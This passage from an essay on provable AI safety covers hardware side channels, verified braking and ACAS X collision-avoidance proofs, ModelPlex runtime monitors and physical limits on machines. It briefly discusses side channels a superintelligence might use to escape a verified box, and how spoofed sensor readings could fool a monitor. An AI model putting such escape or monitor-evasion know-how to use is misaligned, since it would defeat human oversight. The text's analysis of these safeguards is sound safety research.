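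Memory disturbance comes from charges in neighbouring cells and wires, which no digital design describes. Researchers discovered each type by experiment and built models afterwards. *Demystifying DRAM Read Disturbance* (2026) continues the effort to reconcile simulations of RowHammer and RowPress with measurements on real chips. The effects also change as manufacturers shrink the cells. *ColumnKeeper* (2026) reports that about 60% of the rows in one manufacturer's older chips were vulnerable to RowPress, compared with all of the rows in its newer ones. Yüksel and colleagues found that ColumnDisturb could flip bits in one existing memory module within 63.6 milliseconds, just inside the normal refresh period. Refreshing often enough to prevent it in future chips would cut a system's throughput by 42%, though they propose a more selective method that avoids most of that loss.

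Engineers can extend a contract to cover a physical effect they know about. Reineke cites a proof that a small processor called Ibex satisfies a contract about power use. Such a proof needs a model of how the circuit draws power, so engineers must first think to include power. I see no way to prove that a list of physical effects is complete, because the proof would need a model that already contained them all.

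People can still limit how much depends on the list. One method is to run the important software on its own simple chip, with no untrusted program there to disturb its memory or monitor its cache. Another is to control what an observer sees, as Lampson suggested in 1973 when he proposed slowing programs down to hide their timing. If a password check never needs more than 10 milliseconds and always answers exactly 10 milliseconds after a request, someone across the network learns nothing from the delay, whatever makes the check's running time vary. Neither method stops somebody who can hold an antenna next to the chip. But they would remove many of the side channels through which Dougherty expects a superintelligence to escape from a verified box, without anyone having to foresee each one.

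Radiation differs from all these effects because no design can exclude it. A particle from space or from the chip's own packaging can flip a bit at any moment, so the most anyone can claim is that a failure is improbable. Proof still helps with part of the claim. Suppose three copies of a computer do the same work and a voter takes the majority answer. It is possible to prove that the answer is right whenever at most one copy is wrong. If each copy has a probability p of going wrong in an hour, independently of the others, the probability that at least two do is

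3p² − 2p³

If a voter takes the majority result of three copies, and each copy fails independently with a probability of one in a million, the probability that at least two fail is about three in a trillion. The failure probability of a single copy has to be measured, and the calculation is wrong if one event affects two copies at once or causes a fault in the voter.

Dalrymple and colleagues give the bound (1 − ε)ⁿ for a world model that may be wrong. It works well for radiation, because particles strike at a measurable rate. It works poorly for an undiscovered timing leak, because there is no rate to measure before someone finds the leak, and afterwards an attacker can use it every time. It also works poorly for bits that an attacker flips on purpose, since the attacker may be able to flip the same bit in all three copies.

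## From program output to physical effect

Three computers and a voter can make it very likely that the right command reaches a car's brakes. Whether the car then stops in time depends on its speed, its tyres and the road. The seL4 kernel protected the software of DARPA's helicopter, but the kernel's proof does not cover lift or wind. Proving anything about a vehicle's movement requires adding equations for that movement to the model.

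### Stopping before a wall

Suppose a car travels along a straight lane towards a wall at speed v, and its brakes reduce its speed by b every second. It takes v/b seconds to stop, at an average speed of v/2, so it covers

v²/(2b)

A car travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) and braking at 5 m/s² needs 40 m to stop. The controller measures the distance to the wall at least once every ε seconds, so a car at speed v may travel another v × ε before it starts braking. If ε is 0.1 seconds, this adds 2 m, for a total of 42 m.

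Let d be the distance to the wall. The controller keeps the car's speed constant if d > v²/(2b) + vε, and brakes otherwise. The invariant is that the car could still stop in time:

d > v²/(2b)

If this is true at one check, it is true until the next:

- **The car keeps its speed.** It covers at most vε before the next check, so more than v²/(2b) remains, and v hasn't changed.
- **The car brakes.** After t seconds it has covered vt − bt²/2, and its speed is v − bt. The distance it needs to stop is now (v − bt)²/(2b), which works out as v²/(2b) − (vt − bt²/2). Both sides of the invariant have fallen by the same amount.

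Since v²/(2b) is never negative, d is always greater than 0 and the car never hits the wall, however long it drives.

Suppose the road is wet and the car can slow at only 3 m/s². It needs about 67 m to stop, but the controller still waits until about 42 m remain. The car hits the wall at more than 12 m/s, or about 45 km/h. The proof is still correct, because it applies to a car that slows at 5 m/s².

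The theorem holds for every positive braking deceleration b, so it needs no new proof for rain. With b = 3 m/s², the car brakes about 69 m from an obstacle. On ice, where it might manage only 1 m/s², it would need 202 m, and a controller set for ice would brake that far from every obstacle on a dry road too. Engineers have to choose the worst road conditions they want to cover, and only measurements can show how slippery roads get.

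### Programs that contain equations of motion

A system that combines software decisions with continuous movement is called a hybrid system. Quesel, Mitsch and colleagues (2015), in *How to Model and Prove Hybrid Systems with KeYmaera*, explain how to verify one with a theorem prover built for the purpose. In a simplified notation, the car looks like this:

```
repeat any number of times:
  if d > v²/(2b) + v·ε then a := 0 else a := −b
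  t := 0
  d′ = −v, v′ = a, t′ = 1   as long as v ≥ 0 and t ≤ ε
```

The last line is a set of differential equations, in which d′ is the rate at which d changes. The car may move according to them for any time up to ε, so the proof also covers a controller that checks more often. The condition v ≥ 0 is needed because the equations alone would make a braking car stop and then drive backwards.

The claim is a Hoare triple, with d > v²/(2b) as the precondition and d > 0 as the postcondition. The prover handles assignments by substitution, as in the proof of the limiter, and the loop with an invariant. It can handle the differential equations by substituting their solution, as in the braking case above.

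Many equations of motion have no convenient solution. The prover can then compare rates of change, a method called differential induction. While the car brakes, d changes at the rate −v, and v²/(2b) changes at the rate 2v × (−b)/(2b), which is also −v. So if d is greater than v²/(2b) at the start, it stays greater, and the proof doesn't require solving for the car's position over time.

The remaining formula is about real numbers. An algorithm can decide any such formula, but the time it needs can grow doubly exponentially. As with ordinary programs, a person sometimes has to supply an invariant or guide the proof.

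A small modeling choice can determine whether the theorem applies to a real car. Quesel and colleagues describe *event-triggered* models, in which the controller reacts at the exact moment something happens. These models are often easier to verify, and in one, braking 40 m from the wall would be provably safe. But a real controller that checks every 0.1 seconds might start braking 2 m too late, and the car would hit the wall at about 4.5 m/s.

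### ACAS X: proofs about aircraft

ACAS X is a collision avoidance system for airliners, developed under the US Federal Aviation Administration. When another aircraft, the intruder, comes too close, ACAS X advises the pilot to climb, descend or hold a vertical speed. It is designed to prevent near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. It chooses its advice from a huge table of scores, which a computer optimized to make these near-collisions unlikely without disturbing pilots too often.

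In *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (2015), Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues worked with the system's developers and defined a *safe region* for each piece of advice, the positions and speeds from which a pilot who follows the advice will avoid a near collision. They proved the regions correct in KeYmaera, then compared them with the table. They couldn't prove that near collisions never happen, because two aircraft may already be too close for any advice to help.

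Suppose an aircraft is flying level, and ACAS X advises its pilot to climb at 1,500 feet per minute (25 feet per second). The pilot reacts at once and accelerates upwards at a quarter of gravity, or about 8 feet per second every second. By the braking formula, the aircraft gains 25²/(2 × 8), or about 39 feet, before it reaches the required rate. It is 100 feet up after about 5.6 seconds, and a pilot who climbs harder reaches that height sooner. An intruder flying level at the original height is in the safe region if it needs more than about 5.6 seconds to come within 500 feet.

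The theorem relies on these assumptions:

- The system knows the position and speed of both aircraft perfectly.
- The intruder flies in a straight line at constant speed.
- The pilot's own aircraft doesn't turn.
- The pilot begins to comply within 5 seconds, or 3 seconds if the advice strengthens an earlier instruction, and continues until new advice comes.

The comparison covered 648,591,384,375 points in the ACAS X table. With a pilot delay of 3 seconds, the advice at 97.7% of them was either safe or had no safe alternative. At the other 2.3%, about 15 billion points, ACAS X gave advice outside the safe region, or no advice, although a safe option existed.

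In one of these cases, the pilot's aircraft was climbing at 3,000 feet per minute. The intruder, 1,200 feet higher and 4,000 feet away, was descending at the same rate. Without an advisory, the two would have passed about 1,000 feet apart. ACAS X advised the pilot not to climb, so the aircraft levelled off, and about 20 seconds later the intruder came within 67 feet of its altitude. The developers traced the fault mainly to how the table estimated horizontal timing, and began improving that part of the system.

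Many of the 15 billion points would not have led to a near collision, because ACAS X can correct its advice a second later, which the model doesn't assume. The comparison also covered only the points in the table, while the real system interpolates between them. Jeannin and colleagues found a design fault in ACAS X before airlines used it, but they did not prove the system safe.

The assumption about the intruder is the least realistic, since its pilot will probably try to avoid the collision too. In 2002 two airliners collided over Überlingen, Germany, although an older system, TCAS, had given instructions to both crews. One crew had followed an air traffic controller's instruction to descend instead of TCAS's instruction to climb.

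In *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*, Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2021) therefore treat the encounter as a game between two players. The intruder may change its vertical speed at any time, even in the worst possible way, and in one model it may also make limited turns. They prove that a pilot with safe advice always has a strategy that avoids a near collision. The proof requires the intruder to be less manoeuvrable than the pilot's aircraft, because a pilot cannot be sure of escaping a more agile aircraft.

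Researchers can also use safe regions to check a neural network. Others had trained networks to imitate the ACAS X table in much less memory, and Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, checked them against the regions that Jeannin's group had proved safe. They only had to show that, for every input inside the invariant, the network's choice is one the proof allows, so they didn't need to analyse the network and the aircraft's motion together.

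For intruders in level flight, the networks were provably safe in two of eight cases, each defined by the advice the pilot had already received. The other six each contained between about 5,000 and 49,000 separate regions of unsafe inputs. In one example the network first advised a climb, then a descent, and the near collision came six seconds later. Teuber and colleagues also trained a network to steer an airship in wind. It did very well on average but was provably unsafe over large parts of its range, because it failed in unlikely gusts.

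The largest network they verified had 270 artificial neurons of the kind that makes verification hard. This is far from the billions of parameters Hatfield-Dodds had in mind when he called proofs about neural networks hopeless. For larger networks, people need a method that doesn't look inside them.

### A monitor for the model

Engineers can leave the controller unverified and check its commands as it runs, as Dalrymple's plan allowed. In *ModelPlex*, Mitsch and Platzer (2016) do this in a way that also checks the model. They ask which conditions a machine has to measure to check that a theorem still applies to it.

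The obvious conditions don't work. A monitor that waits for d > 0 to fail reacts when the car has already hit the wall. A monitor that waits for d > v²/(2b) to fail reacts when full braking is no longer enough. ModelPlex uses three monitors that can react earlier:

- **The controller monitor** checks each command before the machine carries it out. If an AI driver wants to keep going at 20 m/s with 41 m left, the monitor brakes, because the verified rule requires 42 m.
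- **The model monitor** checks whether the model could have produced the latest sensor readings. After 0.1 seconds of braking, the speed should have fallen from 20 to 19.5 m/s. On the wet road it is 19.7, and no run of the model leads there.
- **The prediction monitor** allows for limited deviations until the next check. Suppose a downhill slope may add up to 0.5 m/s². At 42.1 m the verified rule lets the car continue, but by the next check it might have only 40.1 m left and need 40.2 m, so the monitor brakes now.

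A person could easily leave a condition out of such a monitor, so ModelPlex derives it by proof. The prover starts with the claim that some run of the model leads from one set of readings to the next. This isn't true of all readings, so the proof can't succeed in general. The prover simplifies the claim until only arithmetic about the readings is left, and that arithmetic becomes the monitor. For a braking step of t seconds, with v⁺ and d⁺ as the new readings, it is

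v⁺ = v − bt, d⁺ = d − vt + bt²/2, v⁺ ≥ 0 and 0 ≤ t ≤ ε

Sensor readings that satisfy these conditions complete the proof for that step. By induction, a system that has passed every check so far is in a safe state. The slow reasoning happens in advance, so the machine only evaluates a short formula at each step. Mitsch and Platzer evaluate it with intervals instead of single floating-point numbers, so rounding can make the monitor too strict but never too lax.

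Real sensor readings almost never satisfy an exact equation, so engineers have to include the expected measurement error and disturbance in the model. A tight tolerance makes the car brake for no reason, but loosening it means the controller has to keep a larger distance.

The monitor is also a program, and a compiler could introduce a mistake into it. In *VeriPhy*, Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018) built a verified chain from the hybrid model down to the executable controller and monitors, and tested it on ordinary robot hardware. The main remaining assumption is that the robot's surroundings behave as the model describes, and the monitors check this while the robot runs.

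### After the model has failed

When a check fails, ModelPlex switches to a fallback, which for the car is full braking. Mitsch and Platzer can prove the fallback safe only if reality deviates from the model by no more than a known amount and the system has kept enough distance to allow for that deviation. Without such a limit, they guarantee only that the system tries to reduce the danger as early as possible.

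On the wet road, the model monitor detects the problem 0.1 seconds after the brakes go on. By then the car is about 38 to 40 m from the wall and needs about 65 m to stop. The fallback is to brake, which the car is already doing, so it crashes. If the engineers had set a limit on how slippery the road could be, the controller would have started to brake 69 m from the wall and the monitor would have had nothing to correct.

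Gentle braking earlier in the journey would probably not have given a warning. A car slowing at 2 m/s² behaves the same on both roads, and the difference appears only when the driver needs more grip than the wet road offers. A monitor compares the model with what the machine has done so far, so it can't find a mistake in the model about something the machine hasn't yet done.

The guarantee also depends on the sensors. *From bits to atoms* (2026), a survey of safety in robots and other AI systems with bodies, warns that false sensor signals can distort every decision that follows. If an attacker made the speedometer show 19.5 m/s when the car was doing 19.7, the model monitor's check would still pass.

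Even so, such a monitor gives a protection that training an AI model can't, because it is a barrier between a bad decision and a movement. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (2026) argues that a robot whose safety exists only inside its model has no such barrier.

### Limits built into the machine

A machine's physical design can also limit what it does, whatever its software commands. In *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, Young (2025) compares such a limit to a circuit breaker, which trips when the current is too high, regardless of any argument against it. Young wants similar limits on an AI-controlled machine's speed, force and reach.

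The argument begins with two claims about software. The first is that an AI can't reliably check whether it has understood its instructions, because even a simplified version of this problem is NP-complete, which means it is as hard as a large class of problems for which nobody knows a fast general method. The second is that no specification captures all of an ambiguous concept such as harm. Young treats harm as a random variable O and the specification as another, I, and argues that

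I(O; I) < H(O)

H(O) measures the uncertainty about what counts as harm, and I(O; I) measures how much of that uncertainty the specification removes. Since some uncertainty always remains, Young concludes that engineers should limit what the machine can do when its software makes an error.

The two claims support this conclusion less than they seem to. NP-completeness concerns the hardest cases, which a designer can often avoid. The strict inequality mostly restates Young's assumption that the concept stays ambiguous no matter how much data people collect. The case for physical limits is good without either claim, because software can fail for many other reasons.

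A physical limit on the car's speed makes the same error in the model much less harmful. If the motor can't drive the car faster than 10 m/s, the car needs 10 m to stop on the dry road and about 17 m on the wet one, not counting the delay. A controller that wrongly assumes a dry road then underestimates the stopping distance by about 7 m, compared with 27 m at 20 m/s. Similarly, a switch that the Therac-25's filter had to press before the beam could start would have prevented the accidents that Leveson described, even with the faulty program.

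A physical limit needs a model too, since a car with a weak motor can still go faster downhill. But the model is usually simpler than one of the software, and engineers can test the limit directly. Young's paper is a short account of work in progress and doesn't describe a working device. *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (2026) treats it as an open question whether safety can move from software into hardware. It recommends soft materials, which make collisions less harmful. But limits on force or speed wouldn't stop a robot from serving spoiled milk, which the paper points out it can't detect without a sense of smell.

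### How good the models are

Models of different parts of the world vary a great deal in how much they can support:

| | What people can model | What they have to assume | If the model is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Braking | Motion, with a few numbers to measure | A lower limit on grip | The car can slow down, if it has enough road |
| Flight | Motion of both aircraft | Accurate sensors, and limits on what pilots do | New advice may help, if there is time |
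| Biology | Parts of simple cells, for short periods | Too much to list for a new virus | Nobody can recall a virus |
| Human behaviour | Limits on what a person can do through a machine | That nobody finds a way round the machine | Depends on what the person does |

Dickson expected proofs about physical behaviour to cover rough approximations over short periods. The braking and ACAS X proofs are about approximations, but several have no time limit, because induction covers any number of steps. They apply to the real world only as long as the road or the pilot keeps matching their assumptions.

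The known laws of physics, which Omohundro cited in reply, are little help in predicting how well a tyre grips a wet road, because engineers find that out by measuring it. His advice to design systems that are easy to prove things about is more useful, and a car with a low top speed is an example of such a system.

Dalrymple and colleagues wanted world models that include their own uncertainty. The successful proofs use such models, allowing any grip above a minimum, any reaction time up to five seconds, or any manoeuvre within the intruder's limits. Treating people as unpredictable within limits works for pilots because they act through aircraft, which can accelerate only so fast. It works less well for pedestrians. If the model lets somebody step in front of the car at any moment, only a car that never moves can be proved safe. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) verifies controllers for self-driving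 cars under a set of rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, and notes that a safety proof does not show whether the model represents useful driving.

Dougherty's view that proof needs other safeguards around it matches how these systems work, since Mitsch and Platzer supplement an already verified model with monitors and a fallback. But he wanted proofs only where a model of a computer is enough. That seems too cautious, because a simplified model of two aircraft exposed a fault in ACAS X, a real safety system.

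None of these methods transfers easily to the DNA synthesizer. A monitor would need a measurement that shows the model of a virus is wrong before the virus infects anyone, and a fallback that still works afterwards. Physical limits on force or speed wouldn't help, because a virus needs neither to cause harm. Engineers might instead build a synthesizer that makes only short strands of DNA, but laboratories can join them into long ones.
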